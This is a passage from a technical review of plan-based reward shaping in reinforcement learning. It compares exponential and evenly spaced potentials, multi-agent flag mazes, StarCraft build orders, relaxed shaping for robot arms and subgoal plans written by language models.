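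We can also read the base as a guess about how many moves each plan step takes. At γ = 0.99, a reward 345 moves away is worth 1/32 of its full value, so potentials with b = 32 would match the states' true values if every plan step took about 345 moves.

### ASGRL

Müller and colleagues were responding to an earlier result that was unfavorable to shaping. Lin Guan, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati presented ASGRL (Approximate Symbolic-Model Guided Reinforcement Learning), a hierarchical learner designed for symbolic models that are incomplete or partly wrong, in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*.

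In one task, a household robot has to pick up a red key, recharge its battery, open a door and reach a destination. The person who writes the model thinks any key will open the door. In a second version of the task, the person also leaves the key and the charging station out of the model.

Instead of following a single plan, ASGRL extracts landmarks, facts that become true in every valid plan, such as has-key or door-open. For each landmark it learns several skills, and it rewards them for reaching the landmark in different low-level states. For example, the battery may be empty when one skill gets the door open and full when another does. A controller then learns by trial and error which skill to use for each landmark. The method requires at least one successful route that achieves the landmarks in an order that some plan allows.

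Guan and colleagues compared ASGRL with an agent whose potential was the number of landmarks met, an idea they took from the 2008 plan-based method. They used the two household versions, a Minecraft-style task, and a small platform game called Mario, with ten random seeds each. ASGRL solved all the tasks with high success rates. The shaped agent, ordinary Q-learning, and two simpler hierarchical learners failed.

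Counting landmarks is closer to goal-count shaping, because the potential does not depend on the position in a particular plan, so this was not strictly a test of plan-based shaping.

### The 2023 experiments

Müller and colleagues compared four learners: Q-learning without shaping, Q-learning with evenly spaced potentials, Q-learning with exponential potentials, and ASGRL with three skills per landmark. Each learner had ten runs of 500,000 moves on each task, with γ = 0.99 and at most 2,000 moves per episode. The environment gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. After every five training episodes, the researchers tested whether the agent could reach the goal with ε at 0.05.

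Their version of plan-based shaping differs from the York method in one respect: the potential depends on the highest plan step the agent has reached so far in the episode. Returning to an earlier step therefore never lowers the potential, and the agent can skip a step by reaching a later one.

All the plans had faults:

| Task | What the agent has to do | What is wrong with the plan |
|---|---|---|
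| Mario | Go down a level, fetch two keys, climb back up and open a door. The ladder breaks after one use, but a one-way tube also leads down. | It leaves out the tube and one hidden key. Its route down the ladder leaves the agent stranded. |
| Household | Fetch two keys, open two doors, recharge and reach the goal. | It accepts any key for either door. |
| Over-planned household | The same task. | It also has ten needless steps in the first room, which end in front of a useless key. |
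| Minecraft | Make a series of tools to harvest grass, without falling into lava. | It collects four pieces of wood, then makes three planks, then two sticks, but the agent can carry only one of each item. |

The exponential potential did at least as well as the evenly spaced one on every task:

| Task | Q-learning | ASGRL | Evenly spaced | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Good | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
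| Household | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster |
| Over-planned household | Same as above, since it uses no plan | Slightly slower than with the shorter plan | No success at any point | Best of the four |
| Minecraft | No success | No success | One run, unreliably, at the end | All ten runs reliable after 150,000 moves |

Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference as large as the one in Minecraft would almost never arise by chance. In the over-planned household, the agent with evenly spaced potentials did worse than the agent with no plan.

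ASGRL's one requirement is that some successful route achieves the facts in the plan's order. No such route exists in Minecraft, so ASGRL fails there. In the over-planned household, it kept carrying out the needless steps. Guan and colleagues give the controller an extra reward of 1 for every subgoal it reaches. This reward does not come from a potential, so the controller can learn to prefer the longer route permanently.

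Müller and colleagues also tried different values of b on the household task, again with ten runs each. With b no higher than 1/γ, the agent never solved the task. With higher values, success rates rose quickly to between 0.8 and 1.0. Larger values of b tended to do slightly better, but the differences were small enough to be noise.

This result agrees with the condition b > 1/γ but is only a weak test of it, because learning would probably also be slow with a base just above the limit. Judging by the task description, the household plan has about six steps, so with b = 1.01 all its potentials lie between 0.94 and 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent then starts with estimates close to the goal reward everywhere and gets almost no extra reward for moving into the goal.

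### Why the two studies disagree about shaping

Müller and colleagues concluded that plan-based shaping can cope with faulty plans if the potential meets its formal requirements, and they imply that the potential in the 2022 comparison did not. Guan and colleagues do not report whether they scaled their landmark count or set the terminal potential to zero. If the count were unscaled and the terminal potential were zero, an agent that had met four landmarks would earn 1 − 4 = −3 for the final move and would learn to avoid the goal.

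The way the agents explored probably mattered more, because in 2023 even Q-learning without shaping did well in Mario, where it had failed in 2022. Every ASGRL skill starts with ε = 1, acting entirely at random, and ε falls by 5% each time the skill reaches its landmark. For the shaped agent and for Q-learning, Guan and colleagues lowered ε by 0.5% after every episode, whether or not the agent had reached the goal. After 600 episodes, ε was down to about 0.05, so an agent that had not found the goal by then had nearly stopped exploring. Müller and colleagues lowered ε only after successes, for all learners.

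Later work from Kambhampati's group also supports shaping. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, had language models write the plans and used the number of subgoals met as the potential. In Household, Mario and Minecraft tasks, Q-learning did clearly better with this shaping than without it, and shaping for even a single subgoal helped.

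Those plans had only four or five subgoals, so we can learn little about long plans from the results. Bhambri and colleagues define the shaping reward for these tasks as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. Idle moves therefore get a shaping reward of zero, and every advance gets the same positive one. This removes the weakness of even spacing, but it also removes the guarantee about the optimal policy, as in Grześ's tests without γ.

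Taken literally, the 2023 paper's exploration schedule keeps the Q-learning agents acting entirely at random until they first reach the goal in training. Shaping could not help them reach it sooner; it could only affect what they learned from their random moves, which would show in the test episodes. Q-learning can learn a good policy from random behaviour, but in Minecraft a random agent would rarely make many tools before it fell into the lava. The paper does not explain how the agents with exponential potentials got so far under this schedule.

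### Long plans or faulty plans

Müller and colleagues attribute the failures of evenly spaced potentials to the length of the plans. They do not state the lengths, but their descriptions suggest about 16 steps for both the over-planned household and Minecraft. This is far below the limit of 99, so every advance still earned a positive shaping reward, and the idle moves are the more likely cause of the failures.

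In the over-planned household, an agent that has completed the ten needless steps has a potential of 10/16, or 0.625, despite having achieved nothing useful. Each idle move then loses it about 0.006. The next step, the first useful one, earns 0.056, which about eight idle moves cancel. With b = 32, the ten needless steps raise the potential only to 32⁻⁶, about a billionth of the goal reward and almost nothing compared with what the useful steps add.

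The needless steps may also have distorted the agent's Q-values. A state in the household task records what is in each cell of the grid but not where the robot has been, so a cell in the first room could have any potential from 0 to 0.625, depending on how many of the ten steps the robot had completed. Unless the state includes the step number, the Q-table mixes these cases, which can distort the estimates in the flag maze too. With b = 32, the distortion is again no larger than about a billionth of the goal reward.

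Both explanations depend on where the faults are in the plan. In both long plans, they came at the beginning, where exponential potentials are smallest. A needless step near the end would do more harm, because with b = 32 the last step accounts for 97% of the rise in potential.

Neither long plan was correct, so these experiments do not show that even spacing fails on long plans in general. In the flag maze, SARSA learned to follow 17 evenly spaced steps, although not in every run. The decline in n may be one reason some of those runs failed.

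### Tiny rewards at the start

A large base makes the early steps of a long plan almost worthless. The next table compares the shaping rewards for a 17-step plan with a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.99:

| Potential | Reward for the first step | Reward for the last step | Idle moves that cancel a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.058 | 0.049 | from no limit down to 5 |
| b = 1.1 | 0.018 | 0.081 | 8 |
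| b = 1.2 | 0.0085 | 0.16 | 17 |
| b = 2 | 0.0000075 | 0.49 | 68 |
| b = 32 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.96 | 344 |

Such small numbers need not be a problem for an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table. Computers usually store these values to about 16 significant digits, however small they are. If every entry starts at 0, an action whose entry rises to 10⁻²⁵ still has the highest value in its state, so the agent will choose it.

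This no longer works if the entries start at some other value. In Grześ's optimistic experiments they started at 600, and the nearest numbers to 600 in standard double precision are about 10⁻¹³ away. The reward for the first plan step would be too small to change the entry.

Other rewards in the task can also outweigh the potentials of the early steps. The 2023 tasks gave a reward only at the goal, but in the flag maze an agent can leave with one flag and earn 100. With a goal reward of 600 and b = 32, the agent's potential at step 16 is still below 19, so until it takes the last flag, no step of the plan gives it a potential as high as the reward for leaving early. With evenly spaced potentials and w = 600/18, its potential exceeds 100 after four steps.

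Efthymiadis's test of discount factors in the flag maze supports this concern. His best value, g = 0.9, corresponds to a base of about 1.1 along a plan, while g = 0.1, which was less successful, corresponds to a base of 10.

### Exponential potentials with neural networks

A neural network handles tiny rewards less well than a table does. Its first estimates are not exactly 0, and networks tend to use less precise numbers than tables, with gaps of about 10⁻⁷ between neighbouring values close to 1. With b = 32, each of the first 12 steps of a 17-step plan earns less than this gap. Only the last two steps earn more than 0.01, and a network's estimates can easily be wrong by that much during training.

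Müller and Kudenko used a base of 32 in all their 2025 experiments, including those in which a deep network learned Cart Pole and Mountain Car. They scaled the original potential to between 0 and 1 before using it as the exponent, so the highest potential was only 32 times the lowest, compared with 32¹⁷ times for a 17-step plan without this scaling.

The same base also produced much milder growth in their grid experiment. The start was 48 moves from the goal, so each correct move multiplied the potential by the 48th root of 32, or about 1.075, just above the 1.053 required for γ = 0.95. Evenly spaced potentials would have penalized progress on more than half of the route, because the limit γ/(1 − γ) is 19 at this discount factor. Exponential growth avoided these penalties without making the early potentials tiny.

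Bases above 32 gave the same results, and the experiments did not test the original potential without the exponential. For Cart Pole, Müller and Kudenko's short conference version contradicts the longer paper on whether agents failed when the constant shift raised the rewards or when it lowered them. In both versions, the exponential potential without a shift helped the network learn faster.

*Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four ways of assigning potentials to the states of a successful attempt, and uses the linear one, which spaces potentials evenly, in its later experiments. One alternative was γⁿ⁻ᵗ for the state at time t in an attempt of length n. This potential grows exponentially with base 1/γ, so every step forward earns a shaping reward of 0. Another version subtracted a constant so that the potential started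 at 0, which gives each step forward a small positive shaping reward. Both versions use a base far below 32.

In their 2026 work with robot arms, Müller and Kudenko limited the potential with an S-shaped function instead of letting it grow exponentially. They argue that when only the goal gives a reward, the order of the shaping rewards matters but their absolute size does not. This claim is correct for a value table that starts at 0, until the agent first reaches the goal. It is doubtful for a neural network when the rewards are as small as 10⁻²⁵. Their experiments did not test potentials built from long plans.

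A smaller base would be a natural compromise for networks. The designer could estimate how many idle moves an agent is likely to make between plan steps and choose b to match. If the estimate is 17, a base of 1.2 is enough, and the first step of a 17-step plan still earns almost 1% of the goal reward. Nothing in the 2023 test of different bases suggests that a lower value would do much harm, but that test used a short plan and a table rather than a network.

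## Use with several agents, in StarCraft and in continuous control

Researchers have also used progress through a plan to shape rewards for teams of agents, for agents playing StarCraft and for simulated robot arms. Each setting adds a difficulty that the single-agent maze lacks. For example, other agents can make a correct plan impossible to carry out, and a robot's continuous state almost never matches a plan state exactly.

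### Two agents in the flag maze

In their 2016 study, Devlin and Kudenko put two agents in a maze with the usual seven areas and six flags. Agent 1 starts in hall A and agent 2 in room E. The episode ends when both have reached the exit, and each then receives 100 for every flag the pair has collected. Each agent observes only its own position and flags, so it doesn't know which flags the other has taken.

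The agents learn separately with SARSA, and each treats the other as part of the environment. They could instead learn a value for every combination of their actions, but they would then have to communicate their actions to each other, and the number of values would grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Devlin and Kudenko compared joint plans, which divide the flags between the agents before learning starts, with individual plans, which each agent makes as if it were alone.

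| | Joint plan | Individual plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Flags A and B, 9 actions | All six flags, 17 actions |
| Agent 2 | Flags F, E, C and D, 8 actions | All six flags, 14 actions |

Each agent's potential depends on its progress through either its own part of the joint plan or its individual plan. The highest potential is always 600, so w is about 67 for agent 1 with the joint plan and 35 with its individual plan.

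Across 30 runs with starting values of 0, agents with a joint plan consistently collected all six flags and earned significantly more reward than agents without one. Agents with individual plans still did significantly better than agents without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko give these results as curves, without a table of scores.

Besides having a better route, the joint plan gives each agent information it cannot observe, namely which flags to leave for the other.

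### When individual plans conflict

The agents cannot both complete plans that include all six flags. Suppose agent 1 takes flag C while agent 2 is collecting flags E and F in room E. Agent 1 then enters room E at step 4 of its plan and finds no flags. It cannot reach any of its remaining 13 plan states, because they all include flag E. Agent 2 arrives in room C at step 3, finds flag C gone and cannot reach its last 11 plan states. A flag the other agent has taken therefore disrupts a plan in the same way as a flag that never existed.

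The agents usually settled this by having agent 1 go straight to the exit. Agent 2 could then follow its whole plan and collect all six flags. The pair still earned the full reward of 600, but later than with a joint plan, so the discounted reward was lower.

Agent 1 occasionally took flag D on the way, or more rarely both D and A. These flags come last in agent 2's plan, so agent 2 lost only one or four plan states. Devlin and Kudenko noticed that the agent that ignored its own plan always took flags from the end of the other agent's plan. This fits the earlier observation that a false flag does less harm the later it comes.

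One of several attempted remedies was a competitive reward. It made agent 1 collect some flags, but pairs no longer collected all six, even with a joint plan. The agents fetched two or three flags and left, because the next flag was often gone.

Starting values of 600 worked better, though learning took longer. Agents with individual plans now often divided the flags as the joint plan would. Their improvement was not quite significant at the study's 0.05 threshold (p = 0.064), and they still did significantly worse than agents with a joint plan.

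With starting values of 0, reducing the overlap between the agents' plans also led to faster learning and better final policies. If each agent plans to collect only four flags, the two plans share two flags instead of six. However, choosing the flags this way requires knowing both agents' plans, which individual planning is meant to avoid.

With 12 flags and starting values of 0, the methods still ranked in the same order, but with optimistic starting values, learning took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

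They then added a third agent. Unshaped agents and all agents whose potential included a flag count did significantly worse than in pairs, while agents with only a joint or individual plan did about as well as before. The layout helped the individual plans because the third agent started in the middle, so most of the important flags had one clearly nearest agent. With two agents, flags B and H had each been about equally far from both.

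Abstract-MDP shaping may handle such conflicts better. Efthymiadis found that agents with separate abstract MDPs coordinated better than agents with individual plans, and typically behaved like agents with a joint plan. This is probably because an abstract MDP still gives useful values for the remaining flags after another agent takes one.

### Which guarantee survives

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore often aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. In 2012 they extended the proof to potentials that change during learning.

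If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem. The single-agent guarantee then applies, so shaping does not change its best reply to the others.

However, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents learn. Suppose two agents each fetch one of two flags and share the following reward:

| | Agent 2 fetches A | Agent 2 fetches B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 fetches A | 90 | 180 |
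| Agent 1 fetches B | 150 | 90 |

The outcomes worth 180 and 150 are both equilibria, because an agent that switches flags on its own reduces the reward to 90. Shaping preserves both equilibria, but if the plans send agent 1 towards flag B and agent 2 towards flag A, the agents may settle on the outcome worth 150 and never find the better division. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that agents learning separately will reach an equilibrium.

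### A build order in StarCraft

Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2013), in *Using plan-based reward shaping to learn strategies in StarCraft*, applied the method to StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. Their agent only has to build a Battlecruiser, an expensive warship, as quickly as possible, and does not fight. Efthymiadis describes the experiments in detail in his thesis.

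The plan is the kind of build order that expert players know: Barracks, Factory, Science Facility, Physics Lab, Starport, Control Tower, Battlecruiser. Each plan state lists everything built so far.

The agent's own state is more detailed. It includes

- the stocks of minerals and gas, each in bands of 50 up to a top band of over 400;
- which of the seven items in the plan the agent has built;
- the number of workers.

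The abstract state is therefore easy to find by ignoring the resources and workers. The agent has ten actions: it can collect minerals, collect gas, train a worker or build one of the seven items. Completing the Battlecruiser gives a reward of 1,000 and ends the episode, and all other actions give no reward. With seven plan steps, w is about 143.

Efthymiadis compared SARSA with and without this shaping in 30 runs of 500 games. Within 200 games, the shaped agent needed only about 50 actions per game, while the unshaped agent still needed about 200 after 500 games. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000 is discounted to about 605 after 50 actions and 134 after 200. Faster learning also mattered in practice because 500 games took 14 to 16 hours even at the game's highest speed.

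The shaped agent also learned to train extra workers, which was not in the plan. Efthymiadis estimated that an agent that trained no extra workers would need 69 actions, 62 of them to collect resources. The shaped agent did better because extra workers speed up collection. Training a worker completes no plan step and brings only a waiting penalty, so the agent must have learned its value from the environment's own reward.

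The study does not show whether the order of the plan's steps mattered. It compared shaping with a correct plan only against no shaping, and a count of finished buildings would have given almost the same potential because the game's rules already restrict the order in which a player can build.

The plan puts the Science Facility before the Starport, but in the standard game a player must build the Starport first. If the experiment used the standard rules, the agent could not have reached steps 3 and 4 of the plan. It would have rejoined the plan at step 5, once it had built the Starport, the Science Facility and the Physics Lab.

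Efthymiadis also tested faulty build orders. Some included units that did not exist in the task, such as Medics and Marines, and others left out necessary buildings. Agents that could revise their knowledge ended up performing about as well as agents with the correct plan:

| Error in the plan | First corrections | All facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Units that do not exist | around game 50 | by game 350 |
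| Missing buildings | around game 30 | by game 200 |

Agents without revision did poorly throughout the 500 games. Missing steps can do more harm here than in the flag maze, where an agent can still complete a plan that omits a flag. One of the faulty plans left out the Barracks and began with the Factory. A player needs a Barracks to build a Factory, so the agent can never have only a Factory. If the program requires an exact match between the agent's state and a plan state, the agent cannot reach any plan state after the start.

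### A path through continuous states

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) uses a different kind of plan, a sequence of L states numbered from 0. In the paper's main task, a simulated robot pushes a box across a table. Each state consists of ten numbers, three for the position of the robot's tip and seven for the position and orientation of the box.

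This plan is a path rather than a STRIPS plan, because it has no operators, preconditions or symbolic facts. The researchers made it by hand, using a model without noise. The robot cannot simply replay it, because it moves at random in 10% of time steps.

To measure progress, the program finds the plan state closest to the robot's current state. If that plan state has number k and lies at distance d, the score is

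f(s) = ½ × (k + 1)/L × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

with σ = 0.2. The middle factor rises evenly along the path, like a scaled step number. The last factor is 1 on the path, about 0.61 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.14 at 0.4. Leaving the path therefore lowers the score, whereas the York method keeps the potential of the last plan state.

Schubert and colleagues used this score in two ways. In the potential-based version, the potential is Φ(s) = 50f(s), and the robot receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the environment's reward. In their relaxed version, the robot receives f(s′) at every time step outside the goal area and 1 inside it.

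They trained 40 agents with each method, using DDPG, a deep learning algorithm. They counted an agent as successful if it left the box within 0.1 of the goal on average over 30 tests. With relaxed shaping, some agents succeeded after about 300 training episodes. No agent trained with the potential-based version or without shaping succeeded within 1,500 episodes.

The relaxed version also did better in the other tasks. In an easier pushing task, most agents succeeded with relaxed shaping, but only one of 40 did with the potential-based version. In two tasks where the robot had to pick up a disk and put it down elsewhere, no agent succeeded with the potential-based version. With PPO instead of DDPG, relaxed shaping was slightly ahead on a simple pushing task and much further ahead on a harder one.

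### Why relaxed shaping learned faster

Schubert and colleagues explain the difference with a small example. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells and must go right to a flag and grab it. It has recorded one run to the left and one to the right, without grabbing the flag in either. The discount factor is 0.7, and the flag's cell has a potential of 0.5.

With potential-based shaping, entering the flag's cell earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the agent stays there, it loses 0.15 at every step, and if it leaves, it loses 0.5 at once. Either loss, discounted to the moment of entry, totals 0.35 and cancels the gain, so going right is worth 0 under the agent's current policy, the same as going left. With relaxed shaping, the agent earns 0.5 for entering and never loses it later, so going right looks better.

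The losses cancel the gain because potential-based rewards telescope. A table of values that starts at 0 can still guide the agent before the losses have spread back to earlier states.

The choice of potential probably added to the difference. The robot tests used γ = 0.9. At that value, an evenly spaced positive potential rewards progress for only about nine steps. The robot's tip moves at most 0.1 per time step in any direction on a table 3 units wide, so most tasks would take more than nine steps.

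The factor of 50 creates another problem. At the end of the path, the potential is 25, so the shaping reward for staying there is −0.1 × 25 = −2.5 per time step. A robot that has pushed the box to the goal also earns 1 per time step, for a total of −1.5, while a robot far from the path gets about 0. Staying at the goal is still the best policy in the long run, but its immediate reward is lower.

Schubert and colleagues chose this potential after comparing several alternatives, but the tests they describe vary its shape and width, not its scale or the discount factor. An exponential potential or a constant shift could have removed some of these penalties. Relaxed shaping beat this particular potential by a wide margin in the experiments, but a better potential might have narrowed the gap.

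### What relaxed shaping gives up

Relaxed shaping can change the optimal policy. Schubert and colleagues define the "optimal final volume" as the smallest set of states that an optimally controlled system is certain to stay within after some point. They guarantee only that, with a suitable discount factor, the best policy under relaxed shaping ends up inside the original task's final volume. It may take a different or longer route there.

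The proof compares two options. If no reward outside the goal area exceeds Δ, staying outside forever earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). If the goal is t₀ steps away, going there and staying earns at least γ^(t₀ − 1)/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is therefore better if

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1))

For Δ = 0.5 and a goal 50 steps away, γ must be above about 0.986. The robot tests used γ = 0.9, which is high enough only for goals up to seven steps away.

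A lower γ is enough if the agent can soon reach a higher reward from wherever it is. If every step can bring a higher reward, any positive γ is enough. The proof assumes that each reward level is a fixed multiple of the one before, but in the experiments the score rises by equal amounts. For those tasks, the argument makes the guarantee plausible but does not prove it.

The agent must also keep receiving the goal reward for as long as it stays at the goal. If the episode ended there with a single reward of 1, waiting nearby for 0.5 per time step would be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent would get more reward by never finishing.

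### Plans written by language models

Two papers from 2026 build potentials from plans that a language model writes. Neither uses a STRIPS planner, so no program checks that each step makes the next one possible.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to divide robot tasks into short subtasks, such as "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". In the same answer, GPT-4o writes code that identifies the current subtask from the robot's state and calculates what fraction of it is done. The potential is the number of completed subtasks plus this fraction. The fraction can guide the agent within a plan step, which a York potential cannot. The policy network also receives a numerical encoding of the current subtask. A person still has to describe the environment's variables to GPT-4o.

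Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 15 simulated tasks with robot arms, running each five times. They compared it with a language-model planner, with reward functions written entirely by a language model, and with rewards written by experts. Their method had the highest success rate on nearly all tasks. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, its success rate was nearly 100%, while the other methods stayed below 15%.

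They also tried rewarding the agent directly for its progress, as Schubert and colleagues had done, but got the opposite result. The success rate rose at first and then fell, even though the agent's total reward kept growing.

The paper's example code suggests a reason. Its progress value rises above 2 as the object nears the goal but drops to 1 when the object arrives. An agent that receives this value at every time step earns more by holding the object just short of the goal than by finishing. Schubert and colleagues prevented this by keeping all rewards outside the goal area at or below half the goal reward. With potential-based shaping, the same error gives the agent a single penalty on arrival, which a large enough success bonus can outweigh.

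The code for the first subtask contains another error. It compares the robot's distance from the object with the robot's distance from the object's initial position. The two distances are equal until the object moves, so the measured progress stays at 0 while the robot approaches the object.

*STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses plans for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot explore. Shaping can therefore only help the agent make better use of the recorded data, whereas in the flag maze it leads the agent to new states.

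A language model writes an ordered list of subgoals and a function that gives each state a step number k, starting from 1. The potential also depends on the time t and the maximum episode length T:

Φ = −t/(T × k)

This potential falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a new subgoal, but the agent gets a much smaller shaping reward for later subgoals than for early ones. Halfway through an episode of 100 time steps, with γ = 0.99, moving from step 1 to step 2 of the plan gives a reward of about 0.25, while moving from step 4 to step 5 gives only 0.02.

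In two small grid worlds, all methods learned the shortest route, and STO-RL needed the fewest training iterations. Gu and colleagues then tested a ball that has to roll through two mazes, with 1,000 recorded attempts for each maze. The table shows the success rates:

| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | 49% | 51% |
| Same learner without shaping | 24% | 17% |
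| Hierarchical learner | 47% | 38% |
| Imitation with the same subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

Shaping clearly helped the underlying learner in both mazes. In the medium maze, imitation with the same subgoals succeeded about as often as STO-RL but took about 26 more steps per attempt on average. Gu and colleagues did not test a potential based on the step number alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the plan and how much from the time term.

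Gu and colleagues also had four language models write plans for the medium maze. Some plans included subgoals in dead ends, but the subgoals were mostly in the right order, and STO-RL still achieved competitive success rates with all four models. STO-RL cannot correct a faulty plan, and Gu and colleagues expect this to limit it in more complex environments.
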